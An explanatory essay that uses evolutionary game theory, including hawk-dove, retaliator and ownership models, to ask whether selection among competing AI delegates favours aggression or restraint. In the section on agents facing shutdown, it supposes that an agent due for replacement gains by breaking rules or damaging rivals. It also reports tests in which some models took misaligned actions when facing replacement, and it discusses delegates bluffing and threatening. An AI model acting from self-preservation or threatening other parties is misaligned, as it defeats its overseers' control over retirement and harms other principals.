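# Selection for aggression or restraint among competing AI agents

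## AI agents as a population under selection

An AI delegate is an AI agent that acts for a person or firm, its principal, in dealings with other agents. Early versions are already in use. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), a paper on teaching language models to negotiate, lists deployed systems that handle customer-service requests, arrange meetings, buy goods, book reservations and schedule property tours. In *Project Deal*, a one-week experiment with employees in San Francisco, the AI company Anthropic created a classified-ads marketplace in which agents represented both the buyer and the seller.

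Some writers expect everyone to have an AI delegate. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, envisions agents as faithful representatives that find partners, negotiate and verify for people. Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, imagines a personal advocate for each individual. In one of his examples, the agent of a family whose child has asthma announces a high price for diesel traffic on their street, and a delivery truck's agent works out whether to pay or take another road.

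Suppose every person has a capable delegate. Many dealings between delegates will be disputes. Two delegates may want the same flat or delivery slot, and each can press its claim, threaten, hit back or give way. A delegate's disposition is a lasting tendency to act in a certain way in conflict that its copies share. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that such traits can be largely independent of the goal an agent receives. For example, two delegates told to get a good price may differ in whether they threaten anyone to get it. Now suppose people keep and copy the delegates that do well and switch off those that do badly. Which ways of handling conflict would become common?

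Researchers usually study questions of this kind with evolutionary game theory. It came out of biology in the 1970s, when John Maynard Smith and George Price wanted to explain why animals of the same species so seldom use their most dangerous weapons on one another. Traulsen and Hauert (2008) note in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* that, unlike older game theory, it studies a population instead of a pair of players and describes change over time. It also doesn't assume that players reason. A strategy spreads because those who have it do well, whether or not they understand why.

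### The three conditions for selection

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles. Individuals in a population vary, different types survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations. The chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* quotes a 1985 restatement in which the traits themselves are inherited, and in which variation, heredity and differences in reproduction are together necessary and sufficient for evolution by natural selection. Lewontin's three principles don't refer to genes, so they could apply to software, although researchers dispute how far AI systems outside the laboratory meet them.

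Delegates vary because they run on different models and receive different instructions from people. The instructions alone can matter a great deal. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran populations of twenty agents on a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents differed only in their system prompt, the standing text a model receives before any task. Some worked through arithmetic problems step by step, while others answered at once.

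Heredity is, if anything, stronger in AI agents than in animals. An exact copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training sets in a neural network, has all the tendencies of the original, and Hammond and colleagues treat the ease of duplicating software as a basic fact about AI systems. Users also share prompts and edit them. But a disposition is heritable only to the extent that the copy behaves in a dispute as the original did, so an agent whose every move depended on its principal's latest orders would have little to pass on. Exact copying can also reduce variation, and Krier expects many specialised agents to descend from a few common ancestors.

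The remaining condition is that some agents are copied more than others, which happens through adoption and shutdown. Developers, consumers and regulators all influence which models people use, copy or ban. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models consumers' influence with 512 simulated users, each running an AI assistant. Users compare their results with those of a random peer, and if the peer did better, they tend to copy the peer's choice of assistant and instructions.

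Fitness here is the expected number of copies that a disposition leaves. Evolutionary game theory assumes that fitness rises with payoff, which is easy to defend for animals. *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* (Maynard Smith, 1974) argues that food, injury and lost time can all be measured by their effect on reproduction, but finds no such common scale for human conflicts. AI delegates fall between the two cases, because their principals might keep an agent for winning disputes but also for being cheap or familiar. *Modelling cultural evolution* (Jansson, 2026) warns more generally that cultural fitness is not well defined and varies with context. The assumption that payoff drives copying therefore depends on how people choose their agents, and it can fail.

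### Selection, learning and design

Selection can make a population of delegates more aggressive even if no delegate changes its disposition, because the aggressive ones are copied more often. A population could also grow more aggressive because each delegate learned from its own dealings that threats work, or because a developer trained all of them to bargain harder.

Hammond and colleagues distinguish design from selection by comparing the training of a single model to the development of one organism, and the decisions that lead to a model's use or withdrawal to the forces that determine which organisms survive. In practice, design and selection overlap. A developer who retires the models that perform worst after release is choosing deliberately, but is also selecting, as a cattle breeder does. Design in the narrower sense of changing what an agent is like supplies new variants for selection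 to act on.

In the simulated market of Pilgrim and colleagues, the population's behavior changed almost entirely through selection. In each of 25 rounds, twenty agents received the same arithmetic problem and earned 100 currency units for any answer. In one version of the market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In another, mistakes carried no penalty, but every token of output (a word or piece of a word) cost one unit. An agent whose balance fell below zero was replaced by a new one, which received a rewritten copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents had no memory and received no feedback, and nobody told them the payment rule or that they could go bankrupt. Over ten runs, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the market that fined mistakes, and average output fell from 309 tokens to 160 in the market that charged for it. These changes came from replacing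 agents, since no individual agent learned anything.

This is evidence that selection can change AI agents under favourable conditions, in this case a harsh bankruptcy rule and a task with one right answer. It also shows that a population can acquire a tendency that none of its members set out to acquire. However, the agents never dealt with each other, so nothing in the experiment resembles a dispute.

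The importance of selection relative to other processes depends partly on its speed. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three mathematical models of how a population adapts after its environment changes. In the "Darwinian" model, each individual's behaviour is fixed, and the population adapts only as better-suited individuals multiply. In the "Lamarckian" model, individuals also learn and pass what they learn to their offspring. In the "agent-directed" model, individuals also generate variants of themselves, evaluate them and keep the best. If learning is effective enough, agent-directed change is the fastest and Darwinian change the slowest. Selection alone can take arbitrarily long when the best type starts out rare, because it only multiplies types that already exist.

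Individuals in these models bet on the state of a shared environment and do not fight each other, so the ranking does not apply directly to conflict. Still, delegates that pass notes to their successors would be closer to the Lamarckian case than to the Darwinian one. But Lo and Zhao find that when agents evaluate their variants against the wrong target, more search only leads them to the wrong behaviour sooner. Selection on real outcomes can eventually correct the population, though perhaps slowly.

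### Evolutionarily stable strategies

If selection does act on dispositions, one would like to know where it comes to rest. Maynard Smith answered with the evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS: a strategy that, once nearly everyone has it, no rare alternative can displace. Write E(S,T) for the payoff that an agent with strategy S can expect when it meets an agent with strategy T. Then S is an ESS if, for every alternative T, either

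E(S,S) > E(T,S),

or

E(S,S) = E(T,S) and E(S,T) > E(T,T).

The inequality on the first line compares how the two types do against S. When S is common, almost every opponent is an S, so this comparison largely determines which type earns more. If T does worse against S than S does against itself, T cannot invade, meaning it cannot grow from a small share by earning more than S.

The other condition applies when T does exactly as well against S as S does against itself. Encounters with S are common but favour neither strategy, so the outcome depends on the rare encounters with T. S resists invasion if it does better against T than T does against itself. If these payoffs are also equal, S is not an ESS, and selection does not change T's share.

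A strategy can be stable in this sense without being the best one for the population. Suppose that S-delegates earn 2 from each other, T-delegates earn 4 from each other, and each type earns 1 when it meets the other. Everyone would be better off if all were T, but S is an ESS because a lone T among S-delegates earns 1 while they earn 2. T is also an ESS, but it outearns S only once it makes up more than a quarter of the population. Maynard Smith concluded more generally that a game may have several such strategies and that a population's starting mix determines which one it reaches. For delegates, this would give the early choices of developers and first users a lasting influence.

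An evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) can also be a mixture. Either every agent varies its behaviour at random in the right proportions, or the population contains fixed types in those proportions. A record of how often agents fought overall would not show which. A game with three or more strategies may have no ESS, and in one computer simulation that Maynard Smith reports, the population cycled without settling.

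### The replicator equation

The definition of an ESS gives no information about how quickly a population moves, or in which direction it moves when no type is rare. The replicator equation fills that gap:

dx_i/dt = x_i(f_i − f̄).

Here x_i is the share of type i in the population, f_i is its fitness, f̄ is the population's average fitness, and dx_i/dt is the rate at which the share changes. A type's share grows when its fitness is above average and shrinks when it is below. Because the difference in fitness is multiplied by the type's present share, a rare type's share grows slowly in absolute terms even when its fitness is far above average.

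The hawk-dove game, the standard model of a fight over a prize, shows the arithmetic. Hawks always escalate and fight until they win or are seriously injured, while doves never fight and give way when the other side escalates. Suppose the prize adds V = 4 to an agent's payoff, an injury subtracts C = 10, and a fifth of the population are hawks. Hawks then earn 2.6 on average and doves 1.6, so the population's average is 0.2 × 2.6 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 1.8. The share of hawks changes at the rate 0.2 × (2.6 − 1.8) = 0.16, so over a tenth of a unit of time it rises from 20% to about 21.6%. Both payoffs then need recalculating, because they depend on the share of hawks. If only one agent in a thousand is a hawk, the rate is only about 0.002, so hawks spread slowly at first, as Lo and Zhao describe.

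Traulsen and Hauert derive the equation in two ways. In the genetic reading, individuals reproduce in proportion to their fitness. In the cultural reading, individuals instead imitate those who do better, with a probability proportional to the expected gain. Adoption of delegates by satisfied users fits the cultural reading well. Jansson adds that a population of individuals who each learn by trial and error can approximately follow the same equation, with expected reward in place of fitness. So an observer cannot tell from a rising share of aggressive delegates alone, even one that follows the equation closely, whether people are copying aggressive agents or existing agents are learning to be aggressive.

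### Drift and the Moran process

The replicator equation describes a population so large that chance averages out. Real populations are finite, so a type's share can change by chance alone, which biologists call drift. The standard model of drift is the Moran process, which *Fixation probability in Moran-like Processes on graphs* (2024) dates to 1958.

In each step of the process, one agent leaves a copy. Each agent's chance of being chosen is proportional to its fitness. The copy replaces an agent picked at random regardless of fitness, so the number of agents, N, stays the same.

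The selection intensity w sets how much payoff affects fitness. Traulsen and Hauert define fitness as f = 1 − w + wπ, where π is the payoff from the game. At w = 0 all agents are equally fit, and at w = 1 fitness equals payoff. Payoffs in a fight can be negative but fitness cannot, which limits how large w may be. An exponential formula, f = exp(wπ), removes this limit. In a group of twenty delegates, four of them hawks, with payoffs fixed at 2.6 for hawks and 1.6 for the others as above, the probability that the next copy is a hawk is 20% at w = 0, 21.5% at w = 0.1 and 29% at w = 1.

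Hammond and colleagues connect the intensity of selection among AI agents with how quickly users adopt and discard agents and developers replace them. In the study of 512 users, selection intensity is a parameter of the Fermi rule, which gives the probability that a user copies a peer's assistant. At intensity 1, a user whose assistant earned one unit less than the peer's switches with probability 0.73, and a user whose assistant earned one unit more still switches with probability 0.27. At intensity 0.1 the probabilities are 0.52 and 0.48, so users are only slightly more likely to switch to a better assistant than to a worse one.

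Suppose a single agent of a new type appears, and the type is neutral, meaning exactly as fit as the rest. If no further types appear, the process can end only when the new type dies out or takes over the whole population. Its chance of taking over is 1/N. At every step, a neutral type with j members is as likely to gain a member as to lose one, so its chance of taking over is the average of the chances for j − 1 and j + 1 members. The chance therefore rises in equal steps from 0 with no members to 1 with all N, which makes it j/N for j members and 1/N for a single agent.

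A neutral newcomer, which is as fit as the rest, takes over a population of twenty delegates one time in twenty, but practically never takes over a population of a million. By Traulsen and Hauert's formula, a newcomer that is always 10% fitter than the rest has about an 11% chance of taking over a population of twenty, so it still usually dies out. One that is 10% less fit has about a 1.5% chance. In a population of a thousand, the fitter newcomer has a 9% chance, compared with 0.1% for a neutral one, and the less fit newcomer has essentially none. Drift can thus spread a harmful disposition through a small group of agents, such as the delegates of one firm, but would hardly ever spread it across a whole market.

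Pilgrim and colleagues measured drift directly in a third version of their experiment, which had no payments and in which two of the twenty agents, picked at random, left each round. After 25 rounds, the agents descended from an average of only 6.7 of the original twenty. The market that charged for output had almost the same turnover, 1.99 agents a round, but its agents descended from an average of 1.3 founders, and in eight of the ten runs they all descended from one. The difference gives a fair idea of what selection added to chance. The version without payments also helps avoid mistaking a bias in new variants for selection. If the process that produces variants favours one direction, a population can move that way without selection. Average accuracy in this version rose from 38% to 67%, which was not statistically significant over ten runs but may reflect a bias in the model that rewrote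 the prompts.

In some games the replicator equation predicts a lasting mixture of types rather than a takeover by one, because each type does better when it is rare. A finite population without new variants eventually loses one of the types, but Traulsen and Hauert report that the average time this takes grows exponentially with population size and selection intensity. In a large market, aggressive and peaceful delegates could therefore coexist for longer than anyone would observe them.

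## The hawk-dove game and the cost of a fight

The hawk-dove game shows how aggressive and peaceful agents can coexist, and how much the outcome depends on the cost of losing a fight. As before, V is the value of the prize and C the cost of an injury.

*The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) analysed the simple version of the game. Biologists often credit the game to the 1973 paper by Maynard Smith and Price, but according to *Game theory in biology* (Leimar and McNamara, 2023), that paper reported a computer simulation of five more elaborate strategies. The table gives the payoff to the agent on the left, with its value when V = 4 and C = 10.

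| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 = −3 | V = 4 |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 = 2 |

When two hawks fight, they are equally strong, so each has an even chance of gaining 4 or losing 10, an average of −3. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk takes the whole prize and the dove leaves unhurt with nothing. Two doves don't fight, and each gets the prize half the time.

### The stable share of hawks

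Let x be the share of hawks in a large population whose members meet at random. A hawk then meets another hawk with probability x and a dove with probability 1 − x, and so does a dove. Their average payoffs are

hawk: x(V − C)/2 + (1 − x)V

dove: (1 − x)V/2.

Subtracting the second from the first leaves

(V − xC)/2.

Hawks and doves earn the same when the share of hawks, x, equals V/C. Hawks earn more than doves below that share and less above it. In the example, V/C is 40% and hawks' payoff minus doves' is 2 − 5x, so hawks earn 1 more at a share of 20% and 1 less at 60%. Selection therefore pushes the share of hawks towards 40% from either side.

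The same balance holds if every agent escalates at random 40% of the time, and this mixture is an ESS. Against the established population, escalating and giving way have the same average payoff, so a newcomer that escalates with some other probability q earns as much as an established agent does. In the rare encounters with newcomers, however, an established agent earns C(V/C − q)²/2 more than a newcomer does, which is positive for every q other than V/C. If the newcomers are doves, for example, an established agent earns an average of 2.8 from each encounter with one, while two newcomers that meet earn 2 each.

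The balance exists only if an injury costs more than the prize is worth. If V is larger than C, then V − xC is positive whatever the share of hawks, and hawks spread until no doves remain. If V equals C, hawks and doves both earn 0 against hawks, but a hawk earns more against a dove, so doves still cannot come back. A population of doves is never stable, however large C is. A lone hawk among them meets no one who fights back and earns 4, while the doves earn 2.

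### What the population loses

With 40% hawks, every agent earns 1.2 per encounter on average, compared with 2 if all were doves. Injuries account for the difference. A fight occurs only when two hawks meet, which has probability (V/C)² (*The Hawk-Dove Game*, University of Florida course notes). That is 16% here, and one of the two fighters loses 10 each time, so injuries reduce the pair's combined payoff by an average of 1.6 per encounter, or 0.8 each.

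Selection doesn't correct this waste, because it depends on the difference between hawks' and doves' payoffs, not on the average payoff. While hawks are rare, the average falls only slightly, because they mostly take prizes from doves and their gains roughly match other agents' losses. At 10% hawks, the average is still 1.95. A market could therefore look healthy for some time while aggressive delegates spread through it.

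Ethologists such as Konrad Lorenz had explained restraint among animals as a benefit to the species. The hawk-dove game explains some restraint without that assumption, and in the example 84% of encounters end without a fight. Grafen (1987) notes in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests* that whether this counts as restraint depends on what one expected, and that the model predicts far more fighting than would be good for the population.

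The figure of 2 for a population of doves may be too high, since it assumes that two doves lose nothing by settling a dispute. Maynard Smith examined contests in which neither side can hurt the other and the prize goes to whoever holds out longer. In the stable population, agents vary widely in how long they persist, and on average two opponents together lose as much by waiting as the prize is worth. He added that rational beings would toss a coin instead, and the loser would leave at once. Two AI delegates could do that in a fraction of a second, if the loser accepted the result.

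### V and C for an AI delegate

Applying the model to delegates requires a definite meaning for each number in the payoff table. Maynard Smith's 1974 paper defines V, the value of winning, as the difference between the prize and what the loser would get instead, such as a territory in a poorer habitat. If a flat is worth 20 to a client and the next available one is worth 16, V is 4. V is therefore small when the prize is easy to replace, even if the prize itself is valuable.

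Grafen similarly defines the cost of losing as the number of offspring an animal could still expect if it retreated, minus the number it could expect if it fought and lost. For a delegate, the cost would be the same difference, measured in expected copies of its disposition.

By that measure, injury may be less serious for software than for an animal. If an opponent corrupts a delegate's memory or gets its account blocked, the principal can often restore an earlier version. But a backup cannot recover money or confidential data the principal lost in the dispute, or repair its legal position. Suppose that in the running example half of the cost of 10 comes from damage to the agent and half from the principal's own losses. A perfect backup would reduce C to 5. If an insurer then covered a fifth of the principal's losses, C would fall to 4, the value of the prize.

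| Cost of injury, C | Stable share of hawks | Encounters that end in a fight | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 16% | 1.2 |
| 5 | 80% | 64% | 0.4 |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Making injuries less severe lowers the average payoff here until C falls to 4, because the number of fights grows faster than the harm from each one falls. At C = 4, the two sides together lose as much in an average encounter as the prize is worth. Below that, all agents are already hawks, so further reductions in C raise the average payoff, but it doesn't return to 1.2 until C has fallen to 1.6. Partial protection from injury could therefore leave agents worse off than no protection.

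Some principals will have better backups than others. When 40% of the population are hawks, a delegate that loses only 5 from an injury earns 1 more per encounter as a hawk than as a dove, whereas a delegate that loses 10 does equally well either way. Aggression would then tend to concentrate among the delegates of principals who lose least from injuries.

The principal's losses count towards C only if they affect which agents people copy. A firm that loses a lawsuit over its delegate's threats will probably replace the delegate, but one that never connects the damage with the delegate may keep it and even recommend it to others. Clear liability could therefore make hawks much rarer. If legal penalties raised C to 40, the stable share of hawks would be 10%, one encounter in a hundred would end in a fight, and the average payoff would rise to 1.8.

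### Ownership as a peaceful convention

Maynard Smith and Parker found a way to avoid fights without higher penalties, and it works much like the coin toss. Suppose that in every dispute one agent already holds the prize and the other arrives later. Each agent is in each role half the time, and holding the prize gives no advantage in a fight. An agent can then fight when it is the owner and yield when it is not. Grafen and others call this rule "bourgeois".

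Two agents that follow the rule never fight. Each keeps the prize when it is the owner and gets nothing when it is not, so it earns 2 on average. A hawk that meets such agents takes 4 from latecomers but has to fight owners, which gives it −3 on average, so its overall average is (4 − 3)/2 = 0.5. A dove earns 2 from a latecomer and nothing from an owner, for an average of 1. Both earn less than 2, so neither can invade. The population earns as much as a population of doves, but hawks cannot exploit it.

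The rule can also spread from a few agents in the mixed population of hawks and doves. A few bourgeois agents do as well as everyone else there, because escalating and giving way have the same average payoff. But bourgeois agents earn an average of 2 when they meet each other, while hawks and doves average only 0.8 against them. This advantage grows as bourgeois agents become more common.

By the same argument, the opposite rule, under which owners give up what they hold to any challenger, would be just as stable. Maynard Smith and Parker thought it unlikely to arise, because owners usually have more to lose. In a related model of theirs, a rule that favours the side with more at stake can spread in a population that ignores roles, but the reverse rule cannot.

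Delegates could use allocated quotas and permissions in the same way. If a shared computing cluster's operator has assigned an hour of processing time to one agent, or a booking system has recorded who reserved a delivery slot first, both agents can look up the owner. The record's accuracy matters more than its fairness, because the convention requires only that both agents identify the same owner.

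Maynard Smith and Parker describe what happens when both contestants act as the owner. The biologist Gilbert let two male swallowtail butterflies occupy the same hilltop on alternate days, so each had been the owner. When he released both on the same day after two weeks, they fought for a long time and injured each other. Two delegates reading different copies of a booking record could also both believe they are the owner. If this happens in a fraction e of disputes, bourgeois agents earn 2 − 5e on average. Once e exceeds 16%, they earn less than the ordinary mixture of hawks and doves.

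Grafen's more basic objection was that the rule is stable only if a latecomer has something to lose by fighting. If territories last a long time, vacant ones are rare, and an animal needs one to reproduce, a latecomer that withdraws will almost certainly leave no offspring, so it loses almost nothing even if it dies fighting. Respect for ownership also raises the value of winning, because the winner can expect to keep the territory. Both effects make the condition V < C harder to meet. Grafen called this the "desperado effect" and applied it to any rule under which some individuals always lose. Deference to size is such a rule because the smallest adult stays the smallest, but deference to age is not, because the young grow old and have their turn.

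Permanent quotas would have the same weakness. A delegate has little reason to respect the rules if they never give it access and its principal will drop it for failing to get any. It has good reason to wait if its turn comes next month. The convention is likely to hold better when quotas expire and rotate, or when there are other ways to get the work done.

The evidence from animals doesn't settle how often a pure convention works in nature. Maynard Smith and Parker cite an experiment by Kummer in which a male baboon avoided conflict with another male after watching him with a female for fifteen minutes. When Kummer reversed their roles with a second female, the other male avoided conflict instead. A similar experiment with speckled wood butterflies at first seemed to confirm the idea, but Leimar and McNamara report that later field observations contradicted it. They conclude that owners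 usually win because they are better fighters or want the territory more.

### Fatal fighting and agents facing shutdown

Grafen's latecomers fight because they have no future reproduction to lose. *The evolution of fatal fighting* (Enquist and Leimar, 1990) makes this idea central to a model in which a contest ends when one side gives up or dies. The outcome depends heavily on the value of the prize compared with the value of the future. An animal that dies in a fight loses the offspring it could still have had, so if it could expect few, C is small and V can easily exceed it. Leimar and McNamara explain that in the extreme case where losers never reproduce, even the weaker contestant has no incentive to withdraw.

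Observations fit this prediction well. Newly emerged honeybee queens fight to the death, although they are probably related, because at most one of them can inherit the colony. Male fig wasps fight over the females inside a single fig, and a comparison across species found more severe injuries where fewer females emerge. By contrast, *Do lifetime contest costs affect the evolution of assessment strategies?*, a meta-analysis of animal contests, notes that males of some damselfly species can find alternatives after losing a mating site. Comparisons between species cannot rule out other causes, but the prediction holds for quite different animals. Leimar and McNamara take this pattern to mean that an animal's prospects in life, more than any threat of retaliation, determine what a fight costs it.

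An AI agent facing shutdown may be in a position like that of the fig wasp. If its principal will replace it next week whatever happens, it has nothing to lose by breaking rules or damaging a rival today. If it will survive only by winning, winning also becomes very valuable. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) reports that some Claude models took misaligned actions in tests when they faced replacement by an updated version and had no other recourse. This is evidence that current models can behave differently when their future is at stake, but not that selection produced the behaviour, since nobody had bred these models from the winners of earlier contests.

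An agent differs from a wasp in that thousands of running copies may share its disposition, and the disposition's fitness depends on all of them. A copy about to be switched off has no future of its own, but if it does something destructive, customers may abandon every agent of the same kind, which could drastically reduce the disposition's fitness. Selection would favour desperate behaviour just before shutdown only if the damage stayed hidden, or if people blamed the individual copy and kept using the others.

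Preserving a retired agent affects these disputes differently from a backup that speeds recovery after an ordinary fight. The prize here is staying in service, so V is how much better that is for the agent than being retired. Anything that makes retirement less bad for the agent lowers V and gives it less reason to fight. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of all publicly released models "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company" (quoted in Haggstrom, *On model weight preservation*). According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, that model, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the full retirement process.

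It is unclear how much such a promise changes. *Model weight preservation*, an essay on the policy, describes it as a good precedent but expresses doubt that it benefits the models directly. In evolutionary terms the benefit is close to zero, because a stored model leaves no further copies unless someone brings it back into use. The promise could still influence a model that considers it when deciding what to do. An agent moved to other work instead of being retired would be more like the damselfly, which can lose one site and try another.

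### Unequal strength, repeated meetings and surprise

So far both sides have been equally strong, which is rare among animals and probably among delegates too. If the stronger side wins 60% of fights and both sides know it, the weaker side can expect 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 10 = −4.4 from fighting back when the stronger one escalates, so it yields. Equal opponents would always fight if C were only 4, but the weaker side should still yield, since it would lose 0.8 on average by fighting back. A recognised difference in strength can therefore prevent fights, but the stronger side gets the prize every time.

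Maynard Smith and Parker found that fights return when opponents misjudge each other. They also modelled a contest of several rounds for a prize worth 10, in which the penalty for losing a round doubled each time, from 1 up to 16. Between equals, 72% of the stable population kept going until they had lost four rounds. When the stronger side won 95% of rounds, the weaker one gave up after losing the first. In their model, contestants that exaggerated their strength but avoided fights they would probably lose could always spread as long as nobody could detect the bluff. A delegate that exaggerates its client's willingness to go to court would be trying much the same thing, and the other side may have no easy way to check.

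The game also treats every encounter as if the two agents had never met and would never meet again. Maynard Smith named previous experience with the same opponent as one of the most important things his analysis ignored. Leimar and McNamara note that social animals may fight while they establish a hierarchy and afterwards settle conflicts by rank without fighting. The delegates of a supplier and its regular customer could likewise remember who gave way last time, and a delegate that won a dispute by threats might find that nobody wanted to deal with it afterwards.

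Finally, the dove's payoff of 0 against a hawk depends on it always noticing the escalation in time to leave unhurt. If hawks could attack without warning, doves would sometimes be injured too. If a dove lost more than 3 on average against a hawk, it would do worse than a hawk does against another hawk. With the other payoffs unchanged, hawks would then take over the whole population, even though the loss from an injury is two and a half times the value of the prize.

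## Retaliators and how conditional restraint spreads or erodes

Hawks always fight and doves always give way, while agents that practise conditional restraint hold back for as long as the other side does. The simplest of these is the retaliator, which starts every dispute peacefully and fights only if attacked.

The American scientist George Price thought that retaliation could explain why animals so rarely kill their rivals. Sigmund (2005), in *John Maynard Smith and Evolutionary Game Theory*, recounts that Price sent a paper on the idea to *Nature* in 1970. Maynard Smith saw its merits but thought it far too long for the journal. Then, during three months in Chicago, he formally defined the evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) and applied it to a game with hawks, doves and retaliators. When he wanted to cite Price, he found that Price had never published the idea and had moved on to something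 else, so they wrote it up together.

### The simulated contests of 1973

Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, asked why animals with dangerous weapons so often follow conventions that limit injury when they fight. Males of many snake species wrestle without using their fangs. Mule deer bucks crash antlers furiously but don't strike an opponent that turns away and exposes its side. The Arabian oryx's horns point so far backwards that two males have to kneel to fight with them. A male that ignored such conventions would seem likely to win more contests and leave more offspring. The conventions could have evolved because they benefit the species only if selection acted between whole groups. Maynard Smith and Price thought such selection was rarely effective, so they looked for an advantage to the individual.

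In their computer model, two equally strong animals take turns. At each move an animal can use conventional tactics, use dangerous tactics or retreat. A dangerous move has a 10% chance of seriously injuring the opponent, which then retreats. An animal gains 60 points for winning, loses 100 for a serious injury and loses 2 each time a dangerous move only scratches it. Animals that escape serious injury also gain up to 20 points for the time and energy they save in a short contest. They remember nothing from earlier contests.

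Maynard Smith and Price entered five strategies:

- A mouse, the equivalent of a dove, never uses dangerous tactics and retreats at once if the opponent does.
- A hawk uses dangerous tactics until it suffers a serious injury or the opponent retreats.
- A bully attacks opponents that behave peacefully, stops if the opponent hits back, and retreats if the opponent attacks again.
- A retaliator behaves conventionally but answers every dangerous move with one of its own.
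- A prober-retaliator does the same, except that it tries a dangerous move at 5% of its peaceful opportunities. It continues if the opponent doesn't respond and stops if the opponent hits back.

They simulated 2,000 contests for each of the fifteen possible pairings. The table shows the average payoff to the type on the left.

| | Against mouse | Against retaliator | Against prober-retaliator | Against bully | Against hawk |
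|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 29.0 | 29.0 | 17.2 | 19.5 | 19.5 |
| Retaliator | 29.0 | 29.0 | 23.1 | 57.1 | −22.3 |
| Prober-retaliator | 56.7 | 26.9 | 21.9 | 59.4 | −20.1 |
| Bully | 80.0 | 11.9 | 11.2 | 41.5 | 4.9 |
| Hawk | 80.0 | −18.1 | −18.9 | 74.6 | −19.5 |

Maynard Smith and Price tested each type by supposing that nearly everyone belonged to it and comparing what every type would earn in that population. Hawks fail because they lose 19.5 on average against each other, while a mouse among hawks earns 19.5 by running away. Mice fail because a hawk or a bully among them earns 80. Among retaliators, however, no type earns more than the retaliators' own 29, and a hawk loses 18.1. Maynard Smith and Price concluded that the retaliator was an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) and that a population would come to consist mainly of retaliators and prober-retaliators.

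They gave two reasons why limited fighting succeeds. Retaliation harms hawks that attack, and an animal that retreats unhurt can usually compete for another mate later. The result therefore depends on the animal having that later chance. If retreating were as harmful as a serious injury, hawk would be the best strategy, which is consistent with the fatal fighting of fig wasps.

By the payoffs in the table, prober-retaliators do better than retaliators only when mice, which they exploit, exceed 7% of the population. Maynard Smith and Price remarked that real populations always contain young, old, ill or injured animals that behave like mice whatever their genes. Some AI delegates probably behave like mice too, because their principals have told them to avoid any trouble. If there are enough of these, a delegate benefits from making an occasional threat and dropping it when the other side objects.

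### Problems with the 1973 result

The claim that the retaliator is an evolutionarily stable strategy is slightly too strong. Mice and retaliators both earn 29 against retaliators and 29 against mice, so selection cannot remove the mice. The retaliator therefore fails the 1973 paper's own definition of an evolutionarily stable strategy.

Testing the payoff table one column at a time also misses stable mixtures. In a population of 58% hawks and 42% bullies, both types earn about 20.4 on average. A mouse among them would earn 19.5, a prober-retaliator 13.6 and a retaliator 11.4, so none of the three can invade. The payoffs that were supposed to explain restraint therefore also allow a population that stays violent indefinitely. Even if all five types started out equally common, bullies would earn the most, 29.9 on average, compared with 23.2 for retaliators.

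Zeeman's *Population Dynamics from Game Theory* reports a similar result for a version of the game with four strategies. Retaliators attract the population only weakly, because tiny changes in the payoffs can alter where it goes. When Zeeman adjusted the game to remove this sensitivity, a population close to all retaliators did return to that state, but the population could then also end up as a mixture of hawks and bullies.

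Hawks and bullies cannot invade a population made up almost entirely of retaliators, which is the part of the 1973 result that still holds. This does not show whether a population would ever reach that state or how long it would stay there, but a smaller game makes those questions easier to answer.

### The hawk-dove-retaliator game

A hawk-dove game with V = 4 and C = 10 can include a third strategy, the retaliator, which fights a hawk on equal terms and shares the prize with a dove or another retaliator.

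| | Against a hawk | Against a dove | Against a retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −3 | 4 | −3 |
| Dove | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Retaliator | −3 | 2 | 2 |

In a population of retaliators, each earns 2 and a lone hawk earns −3, so hawks cannot invade. Retaliators do not fight each other, so they earn as much from each other as doves do.

But doves among retaliators earn 2 as well. When no hawks are about, nobody attacks anyone, and the two types behave identically. The share of doves can therefore rise by drift. Let d be the share of doves and 1 − d the share of retaliators. A rare hawk earns

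4d − 3(1 − d) = 7d − 3,

which exceeds 2 once d is larger than 5/7, or about 71%. For any V and C, the threshold is C/(V + C).

Drift is less likely to make doves common enough for a hawk to prosper when the population is large. In a group of twenty, a hawk would prosper once there were fifteen doves, and a single dove among retaliators has a one in fifteen chance that its type will reach that number before dying out. In a population of a million, the chance of doves becoming common enough is about one in 714,000, although new doves may keep appearing.

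Selection can also help doves. When a hawk attacks, a dove leaves with nothing, but a retaliator fights and loses 3 on average. Retaliators therefore take losses to keep hawks rare, while doves benefit without fighting. Suppose developers keep releasing new hawks, or principals keep asking for them, so that hawks always make up 1% of the population. Doves then earn 0.03 more per encounter than retaliators. Under the replicator equation, this advantage raises their share from 10% to 71% in about a hundred units of time. The change is slow compared with the decline of a small group of hawks among retaliators, which halves in about a seventh of a unit, but it always favors doves.

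Rare retaliators die out in an established population of hawks and doves. In the stable mixture of 40% hawks and 60% doves, everyone earns 1.2 on average, while a rare retaliator earns 0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × 2 = 0. It hardly ever meets another retaliator, and it suffers all the harm of punishing hawks even though most of the benefit goes to doves.

The same game can therefore end in peace or in lasting conflict, depending on where the population starts. Suppose doves and retaliators are equally common at first. If hawks start at 20% of the population, they die out, leaving about two thirds doves and one third retaliators. If hawks start at 22%, the retaliators die out instead and the population settles at 40% hawks. If there are three retaliators for every dove at the start, hawks die out even from a starting share as high as 59%.

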